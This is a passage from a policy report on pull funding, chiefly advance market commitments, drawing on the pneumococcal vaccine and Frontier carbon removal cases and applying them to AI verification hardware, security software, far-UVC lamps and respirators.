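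The AI Cyber Challenge suggests two remedies. A bounty could accept only reports that include an input that crashes the program, so a computer could check them before anyone reads them. This would exclude many real flaws that don't cause a crash, such as a missing password check. The bounty could also apply the challenge's accuracy multiplier, which would leave somebody with one valid report in a hundred only 4 percent of the reward. People might avoid this penalty by opening new accounts.

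Another response is to have reviewers check the AI's findings before maintainers receive them. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft tried this. The companies reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports, which they sent privately to six projects.

Even a valid bug report creates work for the maintainer. The volunteers behind FFmpeg, a widely used video program, criticised Google for sending them real bugs without patches. A bounty could follow the AI Cyber Challenge and pay three times as much for a patch as for a crash. But as long as a fifth of even the best agents' patches are wrong, someone who knows the program still has to review each one.

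Grants are well suited to paying for that person's time. In March 2026, as large numbers of reports were arriving, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million for open-source security from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others. The full amount would pay 50 reviewers $250,000 each for one year. Google's free testing service for open-source software alone covers more than 1,000 projects.

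## How advance market commitments work, and what vaccines and carbon removal showed

An advance market commitment (AMC) pays for each unit sold, so a supplier has to make the product in quantity and find customers for it. This differs from a prize, which pays once for a result even if nobody uses it. The economists Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed AMCs in 2004 for vaccines against diseases such as malaria, which mainly affect poor countries. Most of the evidence on how AMCs work comes from a $1.5 billion commitment for a pneumonia vaccine and a $1.8 billion one for removing carbon dioxide from the air.

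### The hold-up problem

Suppose a company must spend $150 million developing a vaccine and $150 million on a factory, after which each dose costs $1 to make. It will invest only if it expects a price well above $1. But once the factory is built, selling at $1.10 is better than leaving it idle, and a large buyer such as an aid agency knows this and can push for a low price. A company that foresees this may never start, even though both sides would have gained from the vaccine. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

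Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, work out how much capacity is lost. In their model, the company and the buyer bargain after the factory is built, and the company keeps a share β of the gains from trade. If c is the production cost per dose and κ is the cost of the factory per dose, the company adds capacity until one more dose is worth

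c + κ/β

to the buyer. The best point for the two together is c + κ. A company that keeps half the gains therefore builds as if factories cost twice as much as they do, and one with almost no bargaining power builds almost nothing.

An AMC fixes the price before the company invests. The investment makes sense if

s × (P − c) × Q > R + K

where s is the chance of success, P the promised price, Q the quantity the company expects to sell, R the cost of research and K the cost of capacity. In the example, with a one-in-four chance of success and sales of 200 million doses, the price has to exceed $7, because ¼ × $6 × 200 million = $300 million. If the company expects buyers to push the price down to $1.50, its expected margin is only $25 million, and it stays out.

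The condition assumes that the company builds the factory before it knows whether the vaccine works. If the company can wait until it knows, it pays for the factory only one time in four, and a price above $4.75 is enough. This saves the donor a lot of money, but children get the vaccine later. The condition also leaves out interest, which matters when sales come ten years after the research.

### The terms of the contract

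The pneumonia vaccine protects against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. In 2007, five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to an advance market commitment (AMC) for the vaccine. Gavi, an international alliance that funds vaccines for poorer countries, launched the AMC in 2009, and UNICEF signed the supply contracts. Gavi's *1st supply agreements* and *Advance Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines Annual Report* give the main terms.

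| Term | Purpose | Pneumococcal version |
|---|---|---|
| Product specification | Tells companies what to build | Minimum requirements, including the strains covered and the packaging |
| Independent judge | Stops donors from rejecting a good product to save money | A separate assessment committee |
| Top-up | Repays research and factory costs | $3.50 per dose on early sales, for a total of $7.00 |
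| Quantity | Ties the money to capacity | 0.5 percent of the fund for each million doses promised per year |
| Later price cap | Keeps the product affordable when the top-up ends | At most $3.50 per dose |
| Expiry | Limits the donors' liability | Fund closed in 2020, though supply contracts run until 2029 |

In the first round, the drug company GSK promised 30 million doses a year for up to ten years. This entitled it to 15 percent of the fund, or $225 million, enough to top up the price of about 64 million doses. GSK would sell the other 236 million at the capped price or less.

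UNICEF guaranteed to buy only 13.5 million of the 300 million doses, equal to 20 percent of a year's supply in the first year, 15 percent in the second and 10 percent in the third. Purchases of the rest depended on countries asking for the vaccine and, in most cases, contributing about $0.20 per dose. This condition protects donors from paying for a product that meets the specification but that nobody wants. Kremer and his co-authors give the example of a malaria vaccine that arrives after mosquitoes have been eradicated.

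This protection raises the price the donor pays, because the company bears the risk of weak demand. In 2013 Pfizer, the other early supplier, agreed to lower its capped price from $3.50 to $3.30 by the following year. In return, Gavi guaranteed payment of the capped price on 80 percent of Pfizer's contracted quantities for 2013 to 2015. A donor confident of demand can evidently get a discount by taking on more of this risk.

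An AMC is also open to any supplier. *The Body Politic Has Private Parts*, an article on creating markets as a policy tool, defines it as a promise to buy a specified good at a set price from whoever can provide it. In an ordinary advance purchase, the buyer still pays only on delivery but has to choose one supplier beforehand, as a grant-maker does. The pneumococcal AMC began as an open offer and then led to contracts with named companies, which had to qualify first.

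### Paying for capacity

The original plan for the pneumococcal AMC did not tie a company's share of the fund to the supply it promised. Donors would have paid a top-up on each dose until the money ran out. Kremer and colleagues show that this design would give a company without competitors no reason to build a bigger factory.

Suppose a fund of $350 million pays $3.50 on each of 100 million doses. A factory that makes 10 million doses a year collects all the money in ten years, and one twice the size collects it in five. If the unspent money earns interest that stays in the fund, both streams of payments are worth the same today, so the fund gives the company no reason to build the larger factory.

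Under the rule Gavi adopted, a company that promised twice as many doses received twice as much money. Kremer, Levin and Snyder were in the expert group that recommended this change, so they are partly judging their own work, but the reasoning is easy to check.

Capacity matters most when a product is nearly finished. When the product is still far off, the donor also has to pay for research, so the top-up must be larger. A good specification is also harder to write ten years ahead, which makes the countries' contribution more useful as a test of whether anyone wants the product.

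### What the pneumococcal AMC achieved

UNICEF bought 7 million doses under the AMC in 2010, 164 million in 2016 and 161 million in 2019. By then 60 of the 73 eligible countries had introduced the vaccine. In 2018 it reached 48 percent of children in the 73 countries, a higher rate than in the rest of the world. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) puts the number of lives saved at 700,000. Gavi expected more than 225 million children to have been vaccinated by the end of 2019, which implies about one life saved for every 320 children vaccinated.

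These benefits come from the vaccine, and donors might have bought much of it without an AMC. The $1.5 billion was only part of the cost. In 2019 Gavi paid UNICEF $448 million for pneumococcal vaccine. The AMC fund provided $74 million of that, and most of the rest went toward buying the vaccine at the capped price.

To estimate the AMC's effect, Kremer and colleagues compare the pneumococcal vaccine with the vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. Gavi supported both over a similar period, but only the pneumococcal vaccine had an AMC. Coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the global rate almost five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine than for the rotavirus vaccine. If pneumococcal coverage had grown at the slower rotavirus pace, 67 million fewer children would have been vaccinated against pneumococcus, and over 12 million years of healthy life would have been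 lost.

A single comparison is weak evidence, and rotavirus vaccine's worse shortages may have had causes unrelated to the lack of an AMC. *Unjournal Evals*, a set of signed outside reviews, calls for further checks on the paper's estimates. Gavi's 2015 *Pneumococcal AMC outcomes and impact evaluation* also found faster uptake of pneumococcal vaccine than of two other vaccines, but it credits several other programmes and a strong World Health Organization (WHO) recommendation that came before the AMC, as well as the AMC itself.

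But even a small effect would have justified the money. The AMC allocated about $1.3 billion of its fund to companies, and vaccinating the extra 67 million children would have cost roughly another $0.9 billion at $4.50 per dose, including delivery. If the AMC caused the whole gap with rotavirus, each year of healthy life gained cost around $180. If it caused only a tenth of the gap, each year cost about $1,200, still below the WHO's $1,638 threshold for highly cost-effective spending in these countries.

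### Scaling up, not invention

The AMC's first official goal was to speed up the development of suitable vaccines. *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment* (2020), by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, argues that the AMC could hardly have done so. A pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000, and other manufacturers had begun developing theirs before the AMC existed. Poor countries lacked the vaccine because it was expensive.

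Kremer and colleagues accept most of this. The older vaccine targeted strains common in rich countries, but versions for poorer countries were already in late-stage trials when donors made their pledge. Gavi (2020) said the mechanism had achieved everything it set out to do. The final evaluation, which Gavi published later, found no evidence that the mechanism had accelerated research on new vaccines. It did encourage companies to develop vials holding several doses, which made the vaccine cheaper to supply.

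Donors had reasons to choose an easy target. A politician who backs a malaria vaccine may be out of office before it works, and a company with a nearly finished product has more reason to lobby than one with an early idea. Kremer and colleagues suggest launching several AMCs together, some for quick successes and some for distant goals. Nobody has run a large vaccine AMC that began before the research was done, so the original idea remains largely untested.

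The evidence on scaling up is much better, though supply fell short at first. MSF reports a shortage of up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014, which delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries. The companies had built little more capacity than they needed for the doses they had promised, as the theory predicts.

Gavi and UNICEF had contributed to the shortage by leaving 70 percent of the fund unallocated after the first round. They wanted to keep money for new manufacturers, whose competition might lower prices later. Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that offering it sooner could have protected more children. A donor with a fixed fund has to choose between early supply and later competition, and the case for early supply was strong because the disease was killing 700,000 children a year.

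### Did the companies get too much?

The AMC allocated GSK and Pfizer $1.238 billion, or 82 percent of the fund. MSF argues that the price was higher than necessary and that the AMC's designers lacked the information to negotiate a lower one. The companies did not have to disclose their costs. Over the following decade they lowered the capped price by only about 15 percent, while the Serum Institute of India, which joined in 2020, charged $2.00 from the start.

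Kremer and colleagues reply that the relevant comparison is with the lowest price at which a company would take part, not with its production cost. A company also has to recover the cost of its factory, and it may worry that a low price for poor countries will lead richer ones to demand the same. Donors did not know this lowest price. Even after interviewing people in the industry, the expert group could not narrow down the production cost very far.

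In that position, offering too little is a worse mistake than offering too much. A price of $2.00 would have saved $1.50 per dose, but if the companies had refused it, children would have gone without the vaccine. By the paper's calculation, if donors could use the savings to buy a year of healthy life elsewhere for $1,638, the lower offer was worth making only if the risk of refusal was below 1.5 percent. If they could buy one for $150, a risk of up to 25 percent would have been acceptable, so the argument for a generous price is weaker for a donor with very good alternatives.

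The donors probably did overpay, though the reply explains why a careful donor might. Both companies kept supplying the vaccine at around $3, and Kremer and colleagues think at least one would have joined for less than $3.50. The two probably had quite different costs, so a single price high enough for one was more than the other needed. But lower-income countries in the Americas were paying $12 or more per dose outside the AMC.

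MSF's point about competition is harder to rebut, because Gavi's final evaluation also found that the AMC did little to make suppliers compete on price. The largest price cut came when the Serum Institute entered the market with a vaccine it had developed using substantial push funding.

### What happened to the last of the money

The Serum Institute signed its contract in June 2020 and received 5 percent of the fund, or $75 million. Two days later, donors moved the rest to a new fund for Covid-19 vaccines, according to *Billion-dollar pneumonia vaccine fund closes after first non-Western firm wins tender* (Usher, 2020). By Gavi's figures, about $187 million was left.

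The donors do not seem to have broken any contract. The AMC was due to close in 2020, and companies with signed agreements kept their allocations. But Gavi had held money back in every round to attract new manufacturers. The next ones did not expect WHO approval until 2021 or 2022, so any that had counted on the top-up received none of it.

So the promise was reliable for companies that already had a vaccine and much less reliable for those still developing one. An AMC meant to encourage invention would need to stay open well after the first product is expected. Otherwise, a company that needs twelve years to develop a product will see that it could get no reward, either because a rival has a five-year lead or because the commitment expires.

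### Push and pull for Covid-19 vaccines

Covid-19 vaccine buyers used both kinds of funding because they wanted factories running before they knew which vaccines worked. The American government promised Pfizer about $2 billion for 100 million doses, or $20 each, if regulators authorized the vaccine. This was pull funding, but it was an advance purchase from one named company. Serum Institute of India (2020) describes a different arrangement for doses meant for India and other low- and middle-income countries. The Gates Foundation provided $300 million through Gavi at its own risk, and the company agreed to charge no more than $3 per dose. In the supplier's condition, the $300 million covers part of K in advance, so a much lower P is enough. The gap between $20 and $3 doesn't measure the value of the upfront money, because the vaccines and markets also differed. These contracts also don't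 show what an AMC alone would have achieved, since governments were paying for research as well and the whole world wanted the product.

### Frontier's carbon removal commitment

Carbon removal began with almost no customers, because a company that pays to remove a ton of carbon dioxide from the air gets only a tiny share of the benefit. In 2022, Stripe, Alphabet, Shopify, Meta and McKinsey pledged $925 million to buy carbon removal through a new organization called Frontier (ESG Today, *Frontier Raises Over $900 Million for Carbon Removal Investments*). In June 2026, buyers including Stripe, Google and Anthropic added $915 million.

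Frontier's *Progress* page gives these totals for October 2026:

| | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pledged | $1.8 billion | |
| Contracted | $679 million for 1.84 million tons | 37 percent of the pledge |
| Delivered | 91,837 tons | 5 percent of contracted tons |

The average contract price is about $370 per ton, but Frontier's *Purchasing perspectives* lists prices from $227 to $2,515 for mineralization, which speeds up the natural reaction between carbon dioxide and certain minerals. Frontier expects that once the industry is thousands of times larger than it is today, most methods will cost $60 to $200 per ton, and capturing carbon dioxide directly from the air with machines will cost $200 to $300.

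Frontier calls itself an AMC, but unlike the vaccine version, it has no single specification or price that any supplier can rely on. Its staff have examined more than 500 companies, and they negotiate a separate contract with each one they choose to support. In practice, Frontier works as a publicly announced budget for advance purchases. This makes sense for a field with more than 20 competing methods, since a price high enough for one would be wasteful for another. But it means that a start-up has no claim on the money until Frontier selects it, and that Frontier has to judge which companies are likely to succeed.

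Frontier also buys from new companies, in purchases of about $250,000 to $1.5 million, and pays them before they have removed any carbon, which makes these purchases closer to grants. Its larger contracts, typically worth $10 million to $50 million, pay only on delivery. Frontier (2026) reports that these larger contracts made up $254 million of the $264 million contracted in 2025, so early payments were about 4 percent of the total.

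The small purchases help Frontier decide where to risk a large one. Vaulted Deep, which injects organic waste deep underground, first sold Frontier's buyers 1,666 tons of carbon removal and delivered all of it. It then won a $58.3 million contract for 152,480 tons, according to Bioenergy News' *Frontier facilitates $58.3m biomass carbon removal and storage deal with Vaulted Deep*. This resembles how a programme director funds a cheap first phase, except that Vaulted Deep has to finance the second phase itself or borrow against the contract.

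### Did Frontier create new technology?

Frontier's *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026) reports that about a dozen companies were working on carbon removal in 2022 and that hundreds are now. According to Frontier's annual update, by the end of 2024 its buyers had been the first customers for 26 of the 33 companies they paid early. These figures are better evidence of an effect on invention than anything from the pneumococcal AMC, because many of the carbon removal methods had never been sold before.

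This account comes from the buyer itself, and some of the start-ups would have found money without their first customer. More than 350 other companies have begun buying carbon removal since 2022, and several governments have passed laws to support demand.

A promise to buy also drew few teams to at least one promising method. Frontier thinks that grinding up alkaline rock and leaving it in piles to absorb carbon dioxide could become one of the cheapest approaches, yet after it had offered to pay for carbon removal for three years, only a handful of teams were working on this one. Frontier then studied the method and looked for ways to speed it up. In a young field, somebody may still have to identify neglected methods, even though pull funding is supposed to spare the funder that work.

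Delivery has been slow but is speeding up. More than two-thirds of the tons delivered so far have arrived since November 2025. Frontier acknowledges that many companies were late or fell short in 2025, because their equipment performed worse at larger scale or storage sites weren't ready. Such problems are common across the industry. Latitude Media's *Frontier just backed a startup pitching CDR plus energy to data centers* reported that suppliers had delivered about 2.5 percent of the tons they had sold.

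Payment on delivery protects the buyers from most of these failures. At the average price, the tons delivered by October 2026 were worth about $34 million, so most of the $679 million should still be unspent. If a plant never works, its investors lose their money and Frontier can buy from someone else, but it will have lost the years it waited.

The greatest uncertainty for suppliers is whether anyone will keep buying after the contracts end. Gavi kept buying pneumococcal vaccine at the capped price after each company's top-up ran out. Carbon removal has no comparable buyer. At $370 per ton, the entire $1.8 billion would pay for about 5 million tons. Frontier wants an industry that removes billions of tons a year, which would cost hundreds of billions of dollars that only governments could pay.

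Frontier's new money will therefore go to about 10 to 15 companies, mostly in places where governments have adopted supportive policies or seem likely to. The contracts will last eight to ten years, with some deliveries as late as 2040. A company that builds a plant designed to run for 25 years will still have to sell most of its output after the contract ends. By then it will have already paid for construction, and the governments it negotiates with will know that.

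## Purchase commitments for defensive AI technology

Vaccines and carbon removal have each had an advance market commitment (AMC) worth more than a billion dollars. Nobody appears to have signed a large one for AI security, verification hardware or any other technology that makes AI itself safer. A few people have suggested one, and Britain's planned AMC for AI chips would reward performance rather than security.

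### What people have proposed

The proposals are brief. Kraprayoon recommends AMCs in one sentence of a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, for technologies with clear milestones, such as secure computing clusters for training large AI models. The memo doesn't specify a price, quantity or buyer. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)* mentions a group that was considering an AMC for AI safety credits, but doesn't explain what a credit would be. The Institute for Progress has much more detailed plans for verification hardware, but they rely on prizes and research programmes.

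Specialists in advance market commitments (AMCs) have mostly worked on health and climate. The Market Shaping Accelerator, a research group that designs pull funding, has plans ready for commitments worth $10 billion to $12 billion. Its director listed them in an August 2026 article for the Center for Global Development, a think tank. The plans range from sensors for drinking water to a universal Covid-19 vaccine, and none concerns AI security. According to the article, only a handful of AMCs have followed the one for pneumococcal vaccines because they are expensive, take a long time to design and need an institution able to run them.

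*Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms* (Clancy, Esche and colleagues, 2026) uses AI safety as its example of a problem that a funder can describe without knowing what a solution would look like or how to test for one. Such a funder can't write an advance market commitment and does better to pay for exploration. But a tamper-evident box for a chip is much easier to specify than an honest AI system, so the example doesn't cover every protective technology.

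Britain's advance market commitment (AMC) for chips is the closest precedent. In November 2025 the government announced £100 million to act as first customer for start-ups making AI hardware, according to *UK Government backing marks a pivotal moment for next-generation AI hardware* (2025), a blog post by the hardware company Lumai. The government raised the sum to £150 million in June 2026, as part of a £400 million chip budget for a national supercomputer, according to its *A decisive shift to power British AI*. The money is for inference chips, which run AI models after training, provided they outperform the best existing hardware. A separate £18 million programme funds research on hardware security.

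The British AMC will therefore mostly make AI cheaper to run. Still, it suggests that a government will promise money for AI hardware that isn't yet on the market. Adding a security requirement to the next such order would be simpler than setting up a new fund.

### An illustrative order for chip enclosures

IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* describes a possible product for an advance market commitment (AMC). An AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that records or limits what the chip does. Any attempt to open the enclosure would erase its secret keys and disable the chip. A company could then prove, for example, how much computing power it had used to train a model without showing anyone the model.

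Suppose a group of buyers pledges $60 million for 20,000 enclosures at $3,000 each, and each enclosure costs $1,000 to make. These figures, like the others in this example, are only illustrative. A firm that delivers the whole order earns a margin of $40 million. With a one-in-four chance of success, it can expect

¼ × ($3,000 − $1,000) × 20,000 = $10 million

and can justify spending up to that much on research. Competition and delay both reduce the amount.

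| Situation | Research each firm can justify |
|---|---|
| One firm | $10m |
| Two equally placed firms that succeed or fail together and share the order | $5m |
| Two firms with independent chances, which share the order only if both succeed | $8.75m |
| One firm that waits four years for its money and pays 15 percent a year for capital | $5.7m |

Two firms might succeed or fail together because they rely on the same kind of sensor. The buyers would then have the same one-in-four chance of getting an enclosure as with one firm, and each firm would do half as much research. The buyers can't easily prevent this, because an advance market commitment (AMC) leaves the choice of method to the suppliers. A programme director could make sure the two teams used different sensors.

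At the same odds, the $60 million order would also be too small to justify a three-year research programme that IFP estimates would cost about $30 million. That programme covers the second processor as well as the enclosure, and it would end with a mature prototype, not a finished product. To make the research worthwhile, the buyers would have to order 60,000 units for $180 million. They would spend $45 million on average, of which $30 million would cover the research and $15 million the manufacturing.

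The Institute for Progress (IFP) prefers to fund the research directly. It argues that no company has the right combination of skills, resources and incentives to build this technology. An advance market commitment supplies only the incentive, and IFP estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification. But a large order might attract companies from outside the field. Makers of bank card terminals, for example, already build devices that erase their keys when somebody opens them.

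The buyers could support more purchases if users paid part of the price. If data centre owners paid $1,000 per enclosure and the fund added $2,000, the same $60 million would cover 30,000 enclosures and justify $15 million of research. The owners' payments would also show whether anyone wanted the product, as countries' contributions did for the pneumonia vaccine.

### Meeting the letter of a specification

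A specification for the enclosure might contain the four requirements below. A firm could satisfy each of them with a product that gives little protection.

| Requirement | How a firm could pass and miss the purpose |
|---|---|
| Detects drilling, cutting or opening, and erases its keys within a hundredth of a second | It tunes the sensors to the test laboratory's drill, and a laser gets through |
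| Gives at most one false alarm a year per 10,000 enclosures | It makes the sensors so insensitive that a slow, careful attack never sets them off |
| Slows the chip by no more than 2 percent | It passes with today's chip, but overheats with the hotter one that buyers own by the time of delivery |
| Lets an inspector confirm within five minutes that nobody has opened it | It keeps a master key that can issue a clean certificate for an opened enclosure |

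The buyers can't simply drop the limit on false alarms to get more sensitive sensors. If a chip costs $30,000 and every false alarm destroys one, a rate of one false alarm per 1,000 chips each year would cost the owners of 20,000 chips $600,000 a year. At one per 10,000, they would lose $60,000.

An enclosure that meets all four requirements could still fail. The owner of a data centre could leave every seal intact but feed false information to the second processor through an ordinary cable, or train the forbidden model on chips that have no enclosure. The Institute for Progress (IFP) addresses the first problem in its design by connecting the second processor directly to the chip's data path. Enclosures can't address undeclared chips, so IFP also wants intelligence agencies to look for hidden data centres.

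A better specification would describe what the buyers want to prevent. It might require that ten skilled attackers, given three months and full control of a small cluster, cannot run an unreported training job on it. The Institute for Progress has proposed a competition that could test whether a technology meets this requirement. Each team would receive a small cluster of AI chips and make mock agreements with the other teams about how to use it. Teams would win prizes for breaking an agreement without being caught, or for proving that another team had broken one.

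A broad requirement like this leaves more to the judge's discretion. Clancy and colleagues point out that a vague target lets a funder save money by declaring that the product fell short, and that a court may be unable to rule otherwise. As in the pneumococcal AMC, the buyers need an independent judge. In this case, the judge also needs rules, fixed in advance, about the attackers' time, budget and access.

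### Why software fits badly

An advance market commitment (AMC) pays per unit because each extra dose or enclosure costs money to make and protects someone else. Once a company has written a security program, it can make 20,000 copies for almost nothing, so a promise of $3,000 per copy amounts to a $60 million prize for writing the program. The number of copies delivered means very little.

A defensive program does the most good if it is released openly, so that anyone can use and check it for free, but then nobody needs to buy it. A company paid per sale therefore has a reason to keep its code closed, which limits the protection the funder is paying for.

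Attackers also adapt after the test. They can buy a copy of the program and practise against it, which bacteria can't do with a vaccine. The Institute for Progress estimates that AI's cyber capabilities double about every five months. By that measure, a program that passed its test two years before the last payment would face attackers nearly 30 times as capable by the time of that payment. The effect on any particular program is hard to predict, but a ten-year supply contract for a fixed version would make no sense.

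### Other ways to pay on results

This problem affects formally verified software least, because a proof stays valid as long as its assumptions hold. A funder could publish a list of important components and a price for each, such as $500,000 for a verified version of the code that reads incoming messages in a widely used server program. It could pay half when independent checkers accept the proof and the other half a year later if major software distributors have adopted the component. Adoption would replace the sale as evidence that somebody wants the product. The funder would have to write every specification itself and set prices carefully, since suppliers would start with the components that paid best for the least work.

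A subscription suits a program that needs constant maintenance. Clancy and colleagues give the example of Britain's health department, which pays drug companies a fixed annual fee for access to effective antibiotics. Doctors should use new antibiotics sparingly, so a company paid per pill would either earn too little or have a reason to encourage overuse. The value of free software also has little to do with the number of sales. Buyers could pay an annual fee for as long as a security program remained free and its developers kept it up to date.

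Buyers could also make the fee depend on passing new attack tests. Suppose they offer $10 million a year for up to five years, with payments ending if the supplier fails a test. If the supplier has an 80 percent chance of passing each annual test after the first payment, it can expect about $34 million in total. To give it the same incentive as a guaranteed $50 million, the buyers would have to raise the fee to almost $15 million a year. They would also have to set aside the money for all five years at the start. Otherwise the supplier would have to bargain again each year, after already paying for development.

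Milestone payments help a supplier that can't afford to wait until the product is finished to be paid. NASA awarded Kistler Aerospace a contract to resupply the International Space Station, but withdrew it because of legal and procurement challenges. NASA then held an open competition and paid fixed sums for completing development milestones, which allowed less wealthy companies such as SpaceX to take part. In the enclosure example, the $10 million of research might consist of $4 million for a prototype and $6 million for a finished product. If the buyers paid $4 million for a prototype that survived a week of attacks, the firm's maximum loss would fall from $10 million to $6 million.

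The European Union is also paying for new influenza vaccines in phases. HaDEA's *New EU4Health contracts signed following pre-commercial procurement scheme* (2026) reports a ceiling of €225 million over 98 months for all phases and contractors. Paying in phases gives the buyer more control than an AMC would, but the buyer has to choose the contractors before anyone has a finished vaccine.

### Who would buy

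Governments are the most natural buyers of verification hardware, because they would sign the agreements that need checking. They could also use the hardware themselves. The Institute for Progress wants the American government to build a data centre secure enough to protect AI models from hostile states. It cites an estimate by RAND, an American research organization, of $37 million to $50 million for a trial facility and $277 million to $345 million for a full-scale one. Such a project would give makers of secure enclosures a first customer with exact requirements.

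Budget rules make longer promises difficult. American agencies generally can't pay out money after the period for which Congress provided it, and an AMC may not pay anything for years. Clancy and colleagues suggest that an outside body may have to hold the funds, as the World Bank did for the pneumonia vaccine. An AMC also produces little that politicians can see before a product arrives, even if companies are working hard on one. CGD's article proposes a permanent "AMC bank" that would write standard contracts, arrange independent tests and make the payments. Such a bank would be especially useful for an order of $60 million, which is probably too small to justify its own institution.

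AI companies have the money to make purchase commitments, and Google and Anthropic have already joined a similar one for carbon removal. AI companies have good reason to buy protection against theft of their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but much less reason to buy a device that could reveal their own breaches of an agreement. A joint pledge would at least spread the cost, but the companies shouldn't control the specification or the tests.

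Cloud providers own many of the chips and would have to deal with the false alarms. IFP compares verification to the odometer, which let used-car sellers prove how far a car had travelled and get a fair price for a good one. A cloud provider might charge a bank more if it could prove that nobody had tampered with the bank's data. The extra revenue would pay for some secure hardware, but a bank has no reason to pay for proof that the provider's other customers are complying with a treaty.

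Insurers seem unlikely to pay for much of a purchase commitment. Suppose an insurer covers an AI company for up to $100 million against theft of a model, and the chance of a theft is 1 percent a year. If enclosures halved that chance, they would save the insurer an average of $500,000 a year, or $2.5 million over five years. That is about 4 percent of a $60 million order, and the calculation excludes harm to the public above the policy limit. An insurer can do more by refusing to cover companies that lack good protection.

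### Demand from rules

A government can create demand without a fund by making the product compulsory. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require location verification for AI chips to prevent smuggling. Chipmakers would have to develop or buy the technology for every chip the law covered, whereas the 20,000 enclosures in the example would protect only a small part of the world's supply.

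But a requirement works best when the product is nearly ready. Clancy and colleagues compare two fuels that a 2007 US law required suppliers to use. Corn ethanol was a mature product, and suppliers met the required volumes. Cellulosic ethanol, which is made from the fibrous parts of plants, still needed research, and production fell so far short that the government repeatedly lowered its targets. Location checks are probably closer to corn ethanol in maturity, while an enclosure that can withstand a hostile state is probably closer to cellulosic ethanol. A company has little reason to invest in meeting a rule it expects the government to relax, whereas an advance market commitment (AMC) gives it a price it can plan around.

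Audit requirements can have a similar effect. RAND studied the security rules for nuclear, chemical and health care companies, which oversight bodies introduced because they thought market forces would not produce adequate safeguards. An AI company that had to show an auditor how it used its chips would need a trustworthy record, even if no customer had asked for one. Legal liability also gives a company a reason to buy protection, but only up to the amount it could pay, and only for harm a court could trace to it.

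A government can use its contracts to set requirements for companies that want to sell to it. CSET's *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* uses the cybersecurity terms in such contracts as a model for AI. It discusses the difficulty of deciding how far to trust a supplier's own assurances and how much to verify. If officials accept a signed form, suppliers will buy the cheapest product that lets them sign it. A contract that required independent testing would create more demand for good tools, but would probably put off some small suppliers.

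Britain also buys innovations more directly. Sovereign AI offers start-ups and small companies up to £100 million in total to develop AI for public bodies, according to its *Procurement* page. The first competitions cover cyber and national security as well as public services, according to the UK Government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*. Having an early public customer is valuable to a start-up, but it isn't the same as having a buyer's promise to purchase a set quantity.

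### Air disinfection and protective equipment

Equipment that removes germs from indoor air has much more in common with a vaccine. Each unit costs money to make, a laboratory can measure how well it works, and most of the people it protects don't pay for it. Germs also couldn't easily adapt to it, since far-UVC light damages almost any virus or bacterium.

People have already proposed pull funding for defensive technology. The Market Shaping Accelerator's *2023 Innovation Challenge* paid 39 teams $4,000 each for suggestions, 22 of which were about pandemics. Two teams proposed far-UVC or similar air disinfection, three proposed protective equipment, and one proposed bug bounties for laboratories that could make deadly viruses. Neither air disinfection nor protective equipment is on the group's 2026 list of designs.

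*Flipping the switch on far-UVC*, a Works in Progress article by an employee of the non-profit Blueprint Biosecurity, notes that most people have never heard of far-UVC and that it lacks the kind of official approval that makes hospitals trust a new drug. *Exploring Far-UVC*, a summary of a report by the same non-profit, explains that no single regulator oversees the lamps, so no company is willing to pay for the expensive clinical research that cautious institutions want to see. A successful trial would help a company's competitors almost as much as the company itself.

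A grant for that research should probably come before any purchase commitment. The Institute for Progress recommends that the American government fund large trials of far-UVC and of glycol vapours, another way to disinfect air. It then recommends updating ASHRAE Standard 241, an engineering standard for reducing airborne infection in buildings, to reflect the results, and giving building owners incentives to buy the equipment. An AMC could provide those incentives.

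A purchase commitment for far-UVC devices might require each device to remove 90 percent of a live test virus from a furnished room within ten minutes, keep people's exposure within safety limits and last for 10,000 hours. The device would also have to limit the ozone and fine particles that far-UVC can add to the air. According to slides published by the FDA, the American drug and device regulator, these increases are significant only when lamps run above current dose limits, so the requirement should be achievable.

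A purchase commitment could pay for clean air however a company produces it, so the funder needn't choose far-UVC. *Are far-UVC interventions overhyped* recommends not tying support to one wavelength of ultraviolet light. Suppose a $300 filter cleans 100 litres of air per second, and a $1,000 lamp does as much good as cleaning 500 litres per second. The lamp costs $2 per litre per second and the filter $3. A top-up of $1 per litre per second would be $500 for the lamp and $100 for the filter, without any official deciding which is better. The fund could hold back half the money until the device had run for a year, to discourage owners from collecting the top-up and switching the device off.

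The price also determines which generation of lamp an AMC supports. Today's gas-filled lamps might fall to about a third of their current cost. Solid-state lamps could in principle cost a twentieth as much as today's lamps, but may need five to ten years and tens or hundreds of millions of dollars of development. An AMC at current prices would mostly pay for more gas-filled lamps, while one at a twentieth of the price would reward only solid-state lamps. Their developers would need grants or investors until they had lamps to sell.

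Few people buy good respirators until a pandemic starts, when demand surges, so the obvious buyer is a government building a stockpile. An order for 5 million reusable respirators a year at $20 each would cost $100 million a year and keep a factory ready to expand. Small prizes can help with design, though they wouldn't pay for a factory. NIOSH (2024), the American institute for workplace safety research, ran a $350,000 competition for devices that show whether a respirator fits, and three winners delivered working prototypes.

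The Market Shaping Accelerator has also designed a $3.5 billion commitment for broad-spectrum antivirals, drugs that work against many viruses, but it never tried to raise the money because it thought the price was too high for donors. By the group's own estimate, each dollar would bring more than $1,000 of benefits. The estimate depends heavily on how likely pandemics are, but the drugs would be a good purchase even at a small fraction of that return. The $3.5 billion is about 17 times what all philanthropy was giving to AI safety each year, but only 2 percent of the OpenAI Foundation's assets.

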